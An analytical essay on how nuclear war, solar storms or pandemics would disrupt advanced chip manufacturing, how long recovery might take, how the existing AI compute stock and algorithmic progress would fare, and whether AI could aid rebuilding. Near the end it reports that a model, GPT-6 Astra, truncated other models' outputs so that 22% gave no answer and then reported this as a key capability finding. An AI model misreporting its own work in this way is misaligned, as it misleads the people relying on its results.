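Much of the modelling comes from the Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters (ALLFED), a non-profit research group. In *Global Industrial Disruption Following Nuclear War*, Blouin, Jehn and Denkenberger (2024) estimated the area each warhead would destroy and compared those areas with a map of industrial sites. They then used seven past disruptions to estimate how far output falls when a given share of industry is out of action. According to Jehn (2026), in *End time economics*, the disruptions ranged from major hurricanes to the Second World War.

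In their main scenario, Russia hits the United States with 2,030 warheads and suffers similar damage. Industrial output falls by about 58% in each country and by at least 20% worldwide. Most of the worldwide loss occurs at undamaged factories. In an earlier version of the estimate, Blouin and colleagues found that destroying 3% of the world's industrial infrastructure could cut output by 25%, because the surviving factories would lose suppliers, power and customers.

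The 20% figure is closer to a minimum than a best guess. It leaves out financial panic, attacks on electrical grids and the spread of the war to other NATO countries. The relationship used to estimate it also comes from only seven cases, and in all of them at least part of the world could still help.

The effect of a 20% loss of industry on chip making would depend on which factories were destroyed. If the loss fell evenly and world industry normally grows by 3% a year, output would fall to its level of about seven and a half years earlier, when leading-edge fabs were already running. But the loss would be uneven. No bombs fall on Taiwan, South Korea, Japan or the Netherlands in this scenario, but the United States has Applied Materials, Lam Research and the San Diego plant where ASML makes EUV light sources. San Diego also has one of the country's largest naval bases. If the war spread through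 NATO, it could reach Veldhoven and Oberkochen too.

A war between India and Pakistan would do much less direct damage to industry. Blouin and colleagues estimate that if each side used 85 small warheads, output would fall by about 5% in India and 22% in Pakistan. *Quantitative, Data-driven Network Model for Global Cascading Financial Failure* (2025) puts the median worldwide loss from such a war, including knock-on failures, at $812 billion, about a thirteenth of what Bloomberg Economics expects from a war over Taiwan. The $812 billion doesn't include the effect of smoke on harvests.

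After a nuclear war, smoke from burning cities could block sunlight for years and might kill far more people than the explosions. In the worst case that Pennsylvania State University researchers modelled, the world's maize harvest fell by up to 87%, according to Gizmodo's *Nuclear winter would be even worse than we thought*. *Food Trade Disruption After Global Catastrophes* (Jehn, Gajewski and colleagues, 2025) found that a severe loss of sunlight could cut food imports by 50% to 100% in many countries. Taiwan and Japan each grow less than 40% of the calories they eat, so chip engineers there could survive the war unhurt and still have to leave in search of food.

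Xia and colleagues estimated in 2022 that famine after a full-scale war between the United States and Russia could kill more than five billion people. *Nuclear war, nuclear winter and the food system* points out that this estimate assumes international food trade would stop. If some trade continued, or if people switched quickly to other foods, many more people would survive.

#### A severe solar storm

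In a solar storm, a cloud of charged gas from the Sun disturbs the Earth's magnetic field. The changing field drives currents through long power lines and into large transformers, which can overheat. A storm in March 1989 blacked out Quebec for about nine hours. The strongest storm on record, in 1859, came before power grids existed.

Experts disagree about how many transformers a storm like that would burn out today, and so about how long power would be lost. In 2012, the body that oversees the reliability of North American grids concluded that the grid would most likely shut down before many transformers failed, and that operators could then restart it fairly soon. A 2013 study for the insurance market Lloyd's of London estimated that 20 to 40 million Americans could lose power for 16 days to two years. Manufacturers build large transformers to order, often with a wait of two years or more,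 and they need electricity to build them.

A solar storm would be the mildest of the three disasters for chip making. It would leave the engineers alive and the fabs standing, and the currents it induces are weaker near the equator, so Taiwan would probably suffer less than northern Europe or North America. If power returned within weeks, fabs might restart much as they do after long blackouts. A nuclear weapon exploded high above the atmosphere could be worse, because it produces a similar slow disturbance and a fast pulse that can damage electronics directly.

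If the power stayed off for years, idle machines would decay. *Risk analysis and mitigation strategies for preventing corrosion during industrial power failure* looks at outages of 5 to 25 years and finds that the cheapest protections are improving design, removing corrosive substances, and coating or wrapping equipment. A fab would presumably have to drain its acids and seal its vacuum chambers in the first few days, while its generators still had fuel.

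People could, in principle, survive such an outage. Cole et al. (2016), in *Feeding everyone if industry is disabled*, concluded that food production without industry could feed everyone several times over. *Non-food needs if industry is disabled* found that nearly everyone could also have water, heating and transport, partly by fitting ships with sails. Both results concern what is physically possible, and governments would have to organise these measures within weeks. Sailing ships would be of limited use to a fab, because much of its liquid helium might boil away while crossing the Pacific.

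#### An extreme pandemic

A pandemic would kill people who run chipmaking machines but leave the machines intact. Covid is a poor guide because chipmakers shipped more chips than ever during it. In 80,000 Hours' *Rebuilding after apocalypse*, the researcher Luisa Rodriguez describes a pandemic that kills half of humanity without causing physical damage, and other catastrophes that kill 90% or 99.99%.

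Rare skills are much more likely to be lost if 90% of people die than if 50% do. Suppose only ten people in the world know how to do some essential job, and that deaths are random. If half of humanity dies, the chance that all ten die is about 0.1%. If 90% die, it is 35%, and if 99% die, it is 90%. In practice, deaths would not be random, because colleagues infect each other. If 99% of TSMC's staff of 83,000 died, about 830 would remain.

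Rodriguez describes a "grace period" in which survivors could use the food, petrol and surplus vehicles left behind by the dead. They would also have plenty of spare computers and phones. This would make life easier, but it would remove much of the demand for new chips while the last people who could make them were still alive.

### Specialists need customers

Adam Smith argued in 1776 that the size of the market limits how far people can specialise. A village, unlike a city, has too few customers to keep a watchmaker in full-time work. The makers of EUV mirrors are an extreme case. They can spend their careers on one kind of mirror only because the world buys dozens of EUV machines a year, a demand that depends on billions of people buying things with chips in them.

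After a catastrophe, fewer people would have to share the cost of a fab. A $30 billion fab costs less than $4 for each of the world's eight billion people. If 80 million people survived, it would cost $375 each, and if 800,000 survived, $37,500 each. *Slowing Moore's Law* argues that progress in chips today relies on selling huge numbers of cheap processors made in a few very expensive fabs.

The second shortage would be of workers, even if every manual survived. Deloitte estimated in 2021 that chip companies employed more than two million people, or about one in 4,000 people worldwide. The same share of a population of 80 million is 20,000 workers. That is a quarter of TSMC's current staff, and they would also have to do the work of ASML, Zeiss, Samsung and the rest of the industry. They could not work only on advanced processors. Wong and Plummer note that processes below 10 nm made up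 less than 5% of the world's chipmaking capacity in 2019, and that a complete electronic system also needs memory, and often sensors, radio chips and power chips.

#### A sudden loss of output

Complex production can also collapse all at once. *Supply Network Formation and Fragility* (2020) studies networks in which firms buy custom-made inputs from particular suppliers. In a simple version, every firm needs m inputs and has n possible suppliers for each, and each supply link works with probability x. The share r of firms that can produce then satisfies

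r = (1 − (1 − x × r)^n)^m.

The inner part of the formula is the chance that all n suppliers of one input fail. The firm needs at least one supplier to succeed for each of its m inputs.

In an illustrative example, each firm needs five inputs and has three possible suppliers for each. About 92% of firms can produce if each supply link works 81% of the time, but none can if that falls to 80%, because every failure causes more failures further along the supply chain. In a world with several separate supply networks, the sudden drop would be only partial. Real firms would also improvise by finding new suppliers or changing the product. Chipmakers would find that harder than most, since many of their inputs have only one supplier.

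By the same mathematics, a small improvement in how reliably firms deal with each other could quite suddenly make complex production possible again. Manheim argues in *The Fragile World Hypothesis* that complexity of a certain kind could itself be a source of global catastrophe.

#### How many people are enough?

No one appears to have published an estimate of the smallest population that could support leading-edge chip making. Existing estimates cover technological civilisation as a whole, and they are guesses. *The True Complexity of Civilization* (2011) quotes an argument by the science-fiction writer Charles Stross that maintaining present technology takes between 100 million and one billion people. The upper figure is roughly the population of the rich industrial countries. The lower figure is based partly on the argument that civil aviation alone may need half a million specialists.

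The writer Zach Weinersmith told 80,000 Hours that a Mars settlement would probably need about a million people to survive without Earth, and possibly many times more. The lowest estimate he had found was 100,000, from an analysis that assumed great advances in robotics. Survivors on Earth would have air, soil and scrap metal, so they might need fewer people.

Electricity gives another rough check. *Society's Resilience to a Total Loss of Agriculture* (2025) uses current American production, about 12,940 kilowatt-hours per person a year, as a cautious estimate of what an industrial society needs. At that level, a one-gigawatt reactor running 90% of the time could supply about 600,000 people, so Stross's minimum of 100 million people would need more than 160 such reactors or their equivalent.

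East Germany is a useful test of the argument from population. It had about 16 million people and limited access to Western technology, yet it showed a prototype one-megabit memory chip in 1988, only a few years behind Japan. In 1989 its planners reported that making a simpler memory chip cost 534 East German marks, while the world price was 4 or 5 West German marks. East Germany also got some of its machines from the West, partly by smuggling. A small country can therefore make fairly advanced chips if its government will pay a hundred times the normal price and it can get tools made elsewhere.

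Making old, simple chips takes far fewer people than making modern ones. Sam Zeloof, an American student, made a working chip with six transistors in his parents' garage in 2018, and one with 100 transistors three years later. But he bought his wafers and much of his equipment second-hand, from an industry that survivors might not have.

### Estimates of recovery from collapse

Most writing on recovery is about whether humanity would ever regain an industrial civilisation, and it rarely discusses chips. *Fruit-picking as an existential risk* criticises authors for rarely defining recovery, and proposes defining it as regaining enough technology to cause another collapse.

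#### Rodriguez's calculation

The most detailed estimate is in a draft that Rodriguez wrote in 2019 and 2020 and later published with a warning that parts were probably wrong. She assumes that survivors have lost both industry and farming. She expects farming to return within years, because it arose independently in several places once the climate became stable. The industrial revolution happened only once, so its likelihood is much harder to estimate. Her central guess is that a second one would take 10,000 years of farming if survivors had no help from the past, and her pessimistic guess is 90,000 years.

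She then estimates how much the remains of the old world would speed things up.

| What survivors would inherit | Effect on the speed of recovery |
| --- | --- |
| Leftover goods, minus used-up natural resources | 0.5 to 1.5 times |
| Knowledge, mostly from books | 1.1 to 2 times |
| Faster population growth, through better health | 1.1 to 3 times |
| Institutions, norms and the scientific method | 5 to 10 times |
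| Possible hostility to technology | 0.9 to 1 times |

Multiplied together, these factors make recovery about 3 to 90 times faster than the first time. That implies 100 to 3,700 years on the central guess and 1,000 to 33,000 years on the pessimistic one. Nearly all of the gain comes from institutions and norms, a factor Rodriguez calls very speculative. Without it, the central range would be about 1,100 to 18,000 years.

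Rodriguez's 97% to 99.99% probability of recovery is only the chance that no natural disaster wipes out humanity before it has had time to recover, given an extinction risk of one in 870,000 a year. It assumes that people will rebuild if they have enough time. With a higher limit on natural risk, one in 14,000 a year, the pessimistic case gives 32% to 93%. Rodriguez has since become more worried about permanent stagnation, mainly because extreme climate change could make farming difficult for a very long time.

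#### Other estimates

In *How long until recovery after collapse?*, Jehn (2024) estimates that going from hunting and gathering to an industrial society would take about 5,000 years, with a range of 3,400 to 8,500. The estimate adds up typical times from history: about 2,000 years to reach settled farming, another 2,500 to reach a society like medieval England, and another 500 to industrialize. Jehn assumes survivors would get almost no help from books and ruins, which largely explains why this range barely overlaps with Rodriguez's central range.

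Both totals are too long for many of the disasters considered here, because survivors would probably still have farming and some machinery. Jehn's last stage is more relevant to these disasters. China cut the share of its workers in farming from about 80% to 25% in only about 50 years, but it could copy and buy from countries that had already industrialised.

The philosopher William MacAskill is more confident. In *What We Owe the Future* (2022), he puts the chance of recovering from a collapse at 95% or more with today's natural resources, and below 90% if people have burned the easily reached fossil fuels. Haydn Belfield, a researcher on global catastrophes, argued in a 2023 book chapter that an unrecoverable collapse is unlikely but that nobody can rule it out. *Modelling the odds of recovery from civilizational collapse* observes that donors who think recovery is almost certain tend to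 put other risks first.

A recovering society might also collapse again. In the notes to his book, MacAskill gives the example of someone who is 90% sure that the chance of collapse in a century is 1%, and thinks there is a 10% chance that it is 40%. If civilisation does collapse, that person should become 82% sure of the higher figure, and their estimate of the chance of a second collapse rises to about 33%. He adds that more realistic starting beliefs would give a smaller rise.

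#### Fuel, books and ruins

The most common objection to this optimism is that the first industrial revolution used up the easily extracted coal and oil. A commenter on Jehn's article argues that industry grew only because of fossil fuels and may never return without them. *Fruit-picking as an existential risk* extends the worry to repeated collapses, each leaving the next civilisation with fewer resources.

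Lewis Dartnell, a scientist who wrote a book on rebuilding civilisation, told 80,000 Hours in 2022 that oil would be hard to get but plenty of coal remains near the surface. One American surface mine produced about 100 million tons in 2018, which Rodriguez says is double Britain's output in 1850. Where there is no coal, people could burn charcoal, as part of Brazil's steel industry does. Forests would soon grow back over abandoned farmland and supply the wood. Metals would be easier to find than before, since cities are full of refined steel and copper.

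Dartnell concludes, in an essay quoted at length in Isegoria's *Can civilisation reboot without fossil fuels?*, that industry must burn something to reach its highest temperatures. Survivors couldn't skip straight to solar panels, because the panels need extremely pure silicon. They would first have to heat quartz with charcoal or coal in an electric furnace, which gives silicon about 99% pure. They would then turn it into a gas, purify the gas by distillation, and grow solid silicon from it on a hot rod. Chips need even purer silicon, with no more than about one foreign atom in a billion. A society would already need plenty of electricity and a good chemical industry to make it.

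Writers also disagree about how much surviving books would help. Rodriguez counts about 2.6 million libraries worldwide, including some 80,000 in countries that are very dry in places and unlikely to take part in a nuclear war. Alexander Rose of the Long Now Foundation puts less weight on surviving knowledge and artefacts. In Long Now's *How hard would it be to restart civilization from scratch*, he points out that people lived among Roman aqueducts for centuries in societies that could not maintain them. Dartnell complains that library books describe today's methods but not the steps that lead up to them.

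The optimists seem to have the stronger argument about basic medicine, farming and electricity, but their case is much weaker for chips. A library might hold a good textbook on semiconductor physics, but not TSMC's process recipes. A small group of survivors might also gradually lose difficult skills, as Henrich thought the Tasmanians did.

### From the first transistor to 2 nm

Rebuilders who had lost every fab and toolmaker would have to work back up through older kinds of chip. The table gives the date each step was first reached.

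| Date | Step | Main new requirement |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1947 | First transistor, made of germanium | Very pure crystals |
| 1954 | Silicon transistors on sale | Purer materials and hotter furnaces |
| 1958–59 | First integrated circuits | Photographic printing of patterns |
| 1971 | First commercial microprocessor, 2,300 transistors | Clean production in volume |
| 1993 | Intel's Pentium, about 3 million transistors | Precise lithography machines, design software |
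| 2010 | 40 nm graphics chips | DUV lithography through a film of water |
| 2017 | Nvidia's V100 accelerator, 12 nm | High-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging |
| 2020 | Nvidia's A100 accelerator, 7 nm | Repeated patterning of fine layers |
| 2025 | 2 nm chips in volume production | EUV lithography and a new type of transistor |

Getting from the top of the table to the bottom took 78 years, but chips became useful for AI well before the end of that period. In 2012, researchers trained AlexNet, the image-recognition program that set off the deep-learning boom, on two of the 40 nm graphics chips. OpenAI trained GPT-3, its 2020 large language model, on V100s. A thousand V100s running at 30% of their top speed could repeat that training in a little over three months. Neither the V100 nor the A100 needed EUV, so rebuilders could have useful accelerators without repeating EUV's 21-year development.

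### Would the second climb be faster?

The rebuilders' greatest advantage would be knowing which technologies had worked. They could start with silicon instead of germanium, and could cut open old chips to see how the layers fit together. Surviving computers could run design software long before anyone could make new ones, and a few lithography machines from the 1990s might still work. The original chip companies usually had to earn back the cost of one generation before they could pay for the next, but a government in a hurry could skip several generations.

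South Korea shows how fast a poor country can build a chip industry. It was in ruins when the Korean War ended in 1953, and 39 years later, in 1992, Samsung was the world's largest maker of DRAM. But American and Japanese companies sold South Korea tools and licences, and foreign customers bought its exports. SMIC had similar help in its rapid progress to 7 nm. Without such help, I would expect even a well-run recovery to take longer than South Korea's.

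The main argument for expecting a slower recovery is that the world would be poorer. A fab cost a few million dollars in the early 1970s and can now cost more than $30 billion, so each step up the table requires more economic resources. Progress also requires more research. Nicholas Bloom and colleagues found that doubling the number of transistors on a chip takes about 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. The notes to *What We Owe the Future* use the same research to estimate that each doubling of technology in general requires about four times the research effort.

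Rebuilders would not have to repeat all of that research, since much of it went into finding out what works. No one knows how much they could skip. If copying took a tenth of the original work and the survivors had a tenth of the original staff, rebuilding would take as long as the original development. The early steps would probably go faster than they did the first time, because they are cheap and thousands of textbooks describe them. But the last few need the largest market and rely most on skills that were never written down, so they could easily take longer.

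The time ranges in the next table are judgements, not model outputs. They are measured from the disaster, and the last three rows assume that the survivors want advanced chips enough to keep paying for them.

| After the disaster | Accelerators like those of 2017 | 2026 leading edge |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Solar storm, power back within two years | 1 to 4 years | 1 to 5 years |
| Nuclear war that spares East Asia and most of Europe | 2 to 10 years | 10 to 30 years |
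| Industry lost on every continent, some towns still with power | 40 to 100 years | 60 to 150 years, or never if too few people survive |
| Return to farming without industry | Centuries | Centuries to thousands of years |

The recovery time in the second row is fairly short because TSMC, Samsung and ASML's Dutch plant would still exist, though they would face shortages of food and American parts. The third row uses South Korea's 39 years as the best case for the older chips. For the fourth row, Rodriguez's quickest recovery starts from hunting and gathering and takes only 100 years. If chips took as long as they did before, that would leave 22 years for farming, steam and electricity.

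Rodriguez told 80,000 Hours that almost any catastrophe with survivors would hit some places much harder than others. New Zealand and parts of South America often look safest in studies of nuclear winter, but they have no leading-edge fabs and don't make lithography machines. If Taiwan, South Korea and the Netherlands kept enough food and power, chip making could recover within decades even if a war killed billions elsewhere. A smaller disaster that ruined those three countries could delay recovery for longer.

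## What the surviving chips and models could still do

Losing Taiwan would stop most of the supply of new accelerators but would not damage the ones already working in American data centres. The compute stock, the total computing power of all working accelerators, would stop growing and then slowly shrink. AI companies could keep using it for years and get more out of it by improving their methods.

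### The size of the stock

Epoch AI measures the stock in H100-equivalents, named after an Nvidia accelerator released in 2022. Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026) converts other chips to this unit by comparing their peak 8-bit operations per second with the H100's. Google's TPUv7 can do about 2.3 times as many as an H100, so a million TPUv7s count as about 2.3 million H100-equivalents. The unit doesn't account for memory or networking, so two stocks of the same size may not be equally useful.

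At the end of March 2026, the world's AI chips had the computing power of about 20.2 million H100s, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI Data Center*. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) reported that the total had just passed 15 million in January, and that those chips needed more than 10 gigawatts of power, about twice what New York City uses. The total has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, with a plausible range of 2.7 to 4.1, according to *Global AI compute capacity doubles every seven months* (2026). It tripled in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*. If it kept tripling each year, it passed 40 million in late 2026.

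In a stock of chips that triples every year, two thirds are less than a year old and eight ninths are less than two years old, so few are near the end of their lives.

Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the stock at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024 (Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute*). OpenAI and Anthropic mostly rent their chips from firms like these.

The location of AI chips is harder to establish than their ownership. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz et al., 2025) found that about 75% of the computing power in its dataset was in the United States and 15% in China, but the dataset covered only a fraction of the world's AI chips. China's largest sites also seem to be much smaller than the world's largest. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* estimates that Huawei's data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, has about 7% of the capacity of the largest.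 A war confined to Taiwan would therefore leave nearly all existing AI chips intact.

### How long accelerators last

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) gives an unusually detailed record of failures during the training of Meta's Llama 3 language model. Over 54 days, 419 unexpected interruptions stopped a run on 16,384 H100 GPUs, about one every three hours. Meta attributed 148 to faulty GPUs, 72 to high-bandwidth memory (HBM) and 35 to network switches and cables. If every GPU and memory fault had destroyed an accelerator, Meta would have been losing about 9% of its accelerators a year. The real loss was probably smaller, because a restart or repair fixes many faults.

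One bad chip can stop a whole training run because the chips have to exchange results at every step. Meta still spent over 90% of the time on useful training, since it saved its progress often and could swap in spare machines. A bad chip disrupts less when the chips are answering users' questions, because small groups of chips do this independently.

Chips can also start to fail together as they age. Oak Ridge National Laboratory's Titan supercomputer ran from 2012 to 2019 with 18,688 GPUs. After a few years, a small resistor on their circuit boards began to corrode, and the laboratory had to replace thousands of the GPUs (Ostrouchov et al., *GPU Lifetimes on Titan Supercomputer*, 2020). After the loss of Taiwan, there might be no replacements to buy. Accelerators sold since 2024 run hotter than Titan's GPUs did, and nobody yet knows how they will behave after eight years.

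If 10% of the remaining stock failed each year, 81% would be left after two years, 59% after five and 35% after ten. The 10% rate is an assumption, close to the upper figure from Meta's run. At the 5% rate used in earlier illustrations, 90%, 77% and 60% would be left.

#### Old chips that still work

In normal times, owners often retire accelerators that still work, because newer ones do more with the same electricity and floor space. The Decoder reported that the H100 had fallen below 10% of Nvidia's AI revenue by January 2026. This drop reflects obsolescence and can't be used to estimate how many H100s had broken.

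The server lifetimes that companies use in their accounts reflect both physical wear and obsolescence. Google and Microsoft spread the cost of a server over six years. In 2025, Amazon cut the period to five years for some of its servers, citing the pace of AI development. Chips can keep working for longer than these periods. Amin Vahdat, who runs Google's AI infrastructure, said in 2025 that the company's seven- and eight-year-old TPUs were still in full use.

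If chip supply broke down, owners would have little reason to retire working chips. They would keep old accelerators running until they failed or until the electricity cost more than the work was worth. Power might become easier to get, because utilities would finish power stations planned for accelerators that never arrived.

Spare parts would be a bigger problem. A technician can replace a fan, a cable or a power supply, but HBM sits inside the same package as the processor, so a failed stack can mean losing the whole accelerator. Network switches also contain advanced chips, and TSMC makes many of those too. Operators could take working parts from broken servers, which works well as long as different parts fail in different machines. It would not help if one part wore out everywhere at once, like Titan's resistors.

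### Better methods on the same chips

Algorithmic progress lets a developer reach the same capability with less computing. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho and colleagues, 2025) puts many models and benchmarks on a single scale, which allows comparisons between models that were never tested on the same benchmark. It then separates the gains from larger training runs from those due to better methods. According to Epoch AI's account of the work, the training compute needed to reach a given capability fell about sixfold each year.

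Other estimates differ a great deal, partly because they measure different things:

- Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, get about 3.5-fold a year, with a range from 2-fold to 37-fold.
- MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) gives 16-fold to 60-fold for matching a capability that some earlier model already had.
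- Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models with the public recipes and data of each year from 2019 to 2025. Better data made training 12 times as efficient, and better model designs 3.7 times. Multiplied together, that is about 44-fold in six years, or 1.9-fold a year.

MIRI's figure is high because companies behind the leaders can copy published methods and train on the outputs of stronger models. The figure is still relevant to a world short of chips, since it suggests that companies could keep offering today's capabilities with a shrinking stock of them. Patel and Han's figure is probably too low for the leading companies, whose best methods are secret and may work better in large training runs than in small ones.

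Anthropic's *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) attributes most of the growth in model capabilities in recent years to algorithmic progress. Most of the Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, including some that advanced the frontier.

About 43,000 H100s running at 30% of their top speed could complete a training run of 10^26 operations in three months. Those chips are about 0.2% of the world's stock of accelerators in March 2026. The training test defined earlier is about when new factories could supply enough chips for such a run, but the owners of the surviving stock would not have to wait for them.

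The final training run, however, uses only a small part of the computing needed to develop a model. In one calculation, Whitfill and colleagues assume that training takes a tenth of a company's research computing and that experiments take most of the rest. With those included, a model of this size would need about 2% of the March stock for three months, which is still feasible.

### How far AI would fall behind

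Effective compute is physical computing power multiplied by the gain from algorithmic progress. If physical computing power triples each year and algorithms improve sixfold, effective compute grows 3 × 6 = 18-fold a year. If a disaster then stopped chip production and 10% of existing chips failed each year, growth would drop to 0.9 × 6 = 5.4-fold a year.

After two years, effective compute would be 5.4² ≈ 29 times its starting level, compared with 18² = 324 times on the old path. The old path would have reached 29 after about 14 months, so AI would be 10 months behind. In general, after T years the lag is

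T × (1 − ln(new yearly growth) / ln(old yearly growth)).

Experiments need chips too, so methods might improve more slowly after the break. If methods improved 2.5-fold a year, effective compute would grow only 2.25-fold, and the lag after two years would be about 17 months.

| Yearly gain from methods after the break | Effective compute after two years | Lag after one year | Lag after two years | Lag after four years |
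| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 6-fold | 29 times the start | 5 months | 10 months | 20 months |
| 2.5-fold | 5 times the start | 9 months | 17 months | 35 months |
| None | 0.8 times the start | 12 months | 25 months | 50 months |

The lag depends most on how fast methods improve without new chips, and is not very sensitive to the other assumptions. If the stock had been growing 3.3-fold a year instead of tripling, the two-year lags would be 10.4 and 17.5 months. Even the failure rate makes little difference over two years. With methods improving sixfold, the lag would be 9.5 months if 5% of chips failed each year and 11 months if 20% did.

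Work by Whitfill and colleagues offers a rough way to estimate how the lag would affect what AI could do. METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, measures a model's "time horizon", the length of task (in skilled human working time) that it completes in half of its attempts. In two families of open models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, models trained with ten times the compute had time horizons nearly three times as long. By that rule, after two years AI would manage tasks about a third as long as on the pre-catastrophe trend if methods kept improving sixfold, and about a seventh as long if they improved 2.5-fold. The evidence for applying this rule to later models is thin, since it comes from only two families of models from 2024.

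A single company could do better than the world as a whole for a while. The leading AI developers do not use most of the world's AI compute, so one with 10% of the stock might increase its share to 30% by renting chips. With methods still improving sixfold, that would shorten its lag by about four and a half months, but it could not do this many times. The chips' owners might also prefer to keep them.

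The projection without a disaster may be too optimistic. OpenAI's spending forecasts imply that its compute will grow more slowly from about 2028, and Whitfill and colleagues calculate that this slowdown alone would delay AI that can do month-long tasks from 2029 to 2033. If growth was going to slow anyway, a disaster would delay progress by less than the table suggests.

### Would methods keep improving?

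The case for the longer lag is that researchers find better methods by running experiments, and the computing power available for experiments has grown very fast. OpenAI's computing power roughly quadrupled in 2024 and again in 2025, according to Epoch AI. Past algorithmic progress may therefore have depended on a growing supply of chips. Kaplan gives algorithms most of the credit but still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

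Whitfill and colleagues write this dependence as an equation:

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ,

where A is the gain from methods so far, E is the computing used for experiments, λ sets how much extra experiments help, and β sets how quickly new ideas become harder to find. As long as E grows at a steady rate, A does too. If E stops growing, each year's gain is smaller than the last. Starting from sixfold a year, with β at 0.5, methods would improve about 3.6-fold in the first year after the break and 2.2-fold in the second. With β at 1, the gains would be 2.8-fold and 1.6-fold. Nobody knows the right value of β, but the averages, 2.8-fold and 2.1-fold a year, are on either side of the 2.5-fold in the table.

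Some methods also help more in larger training runs (Davidson 2026, *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*). If training runs stopped growing, these methods would help less than expected. Davidson thinks this effect is small, given how AI companies probably measure their progress.

The equation leaves out researchers, which is its most doubtful feature now that AI does some of the research. When Whitfill and colleagues added human staff, halving the growth of compute still cut the growth of time horizons by about 45%, compared with 50% without them. But AI systems can add research labour much faster than a company can hire.

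There are signs that this is already happening. Time horizons doubled about every seven months in the data that Whitfill and colleagues used, which end in 2025. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that time horizons on METR's mostly software tasks were doubling about every 3.6 months by November 2026. The growth rate of the world's compute stock did not double over that period.

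According to Globaia's summary, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) found that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, and attributed roughly 80% of the speed-up to AI. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause. It stressed that its findings were uncertain, and outsiders cannot check the 80% estimate because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

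Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that AI accounts for less than half of the speed-up. When researchers become more productive, a company has good reason to give them more chips for experiments, and those extra chips account for part of the speed-up. In Tadepalli's equation, the pace of software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. Doubling both inputs doubles the pace, while doubling only labour raises it by 46%. AI systems doing research could therefore partly make up for a fixed stock of chips, although they would need some of those chips to run on.

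*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes that AI companies limit research on new capabilities to 15% of their compute, down from 64% in its example. It estimates that this would delay an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves itself, by only about a year. The limit would cut research computing far more than two years of chip failures would, so people who expect AI to take over its own development soon should expect a supply break to matter less.

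The evidence seems to favour something closer to the 2.5-fold case, except perhaps in the first year. Laboratories would start with many ideas not yet tested at full scale, and with AI systems that speed up research. Progress would probably slow as they worked through the easier ideas on a shrinking stock of chips. A lag of 12 to 17 months after two years looks reasonable, with the lower end more likely if AI labour is driving the recent speed-up. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports that Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish is more optimistic and thinks progress may accelerate as AI does more of the research on algorithms, even without much larger training runs.

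### AI as a help in rebuilding

Rebuilders after a regional loss would have AI that can do engineering work, which nobody had when EUV lithography was first developed. Setting aside 1% of the March 2026 chip stock, or about 200,000 H100-equivalents, would let them run plenty of it.

Today's models were trained on much of the public literature on chipmaking and could answer questions about it in many languages. Their training data presumably did not include TSMC's process recipes. A company that still had its internal files could give a model access to them, and the model could search years of machine logs much faster than a new engineer could.

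The surviving models are strongest at work that a computer can check. Kinniment and colleagues found that public models could complete software tasks that take a skilled person up to 27 hours, and that they usually matched or beat the skilled people tested on coding and optimisation. Some of the work after a regional loss can be checked by computer, such as moving a chip design from TSMC's process to Intel's or Samsung's. This requires redoing the layout of billions of transistors, and software can test whether the new layout follows the fab's rules and should run fast enough. AI could probably save the most time here, as long as the new fab's design files were accurate.

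Finding out why a wafer failed takes more judgement, and models are weaker at that. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). But METR rated the newest models just above its bar for this kind of work, up from clearly below it a year before.

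Epoch AI tested six models on its own staff's work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, November 2026) found that none met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees. On average, GPT-6.2 Astra met 65% of that standard and Claude Fable 5.2 met 82%. The models tended to settle for their first attempt and had trouble picking out the important findings.

*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes a mistake from the previous round that would be especially damaging in a fab. In a small experiment on other models, GPT-6 Astra limited the length of their output too tightly, so 22% of the runs gave no answer. It then reported the missing answers as a key finding about what the models could do. An engineer who mistook the effect of a badly set instrument for a fault in the wafers could waste months, because each test of a full process takes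 about three months.

*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) argues that benchmarks exaggerate what AI can do in practice. Naam finds that, at an 80% success rate, time horizons estimated from benchmark scores are 33 times as long as those OpenAI measured on its own internal work, and 41 times as long as Google's. If Naam is right, METR's 27-hour horizon is weak evidence of how well a model would perform in an unfamiliar fab.

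#### Skills that nobody recorded

A model cannot have read details that nobody wrote down, but some of them can be inferred from written material. Given the position of the TEA laser's capacitor, a model could have calculated the wire's inductance and shown the builders that the wire was too long. The physicists Collins studied could also have done this calculation, but they did not think of it.

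Fogbank is a harder case, because no document or theory identified the impurity it needed. A model might usefully have suggested comparing the purity of old and new batches, but someone would still have had to make and test them. Engineers who escaped from Taiwan would know many details that fall between these two cases in difficulty. AI could interview them to help record what they knew, then use the results to train new staff.

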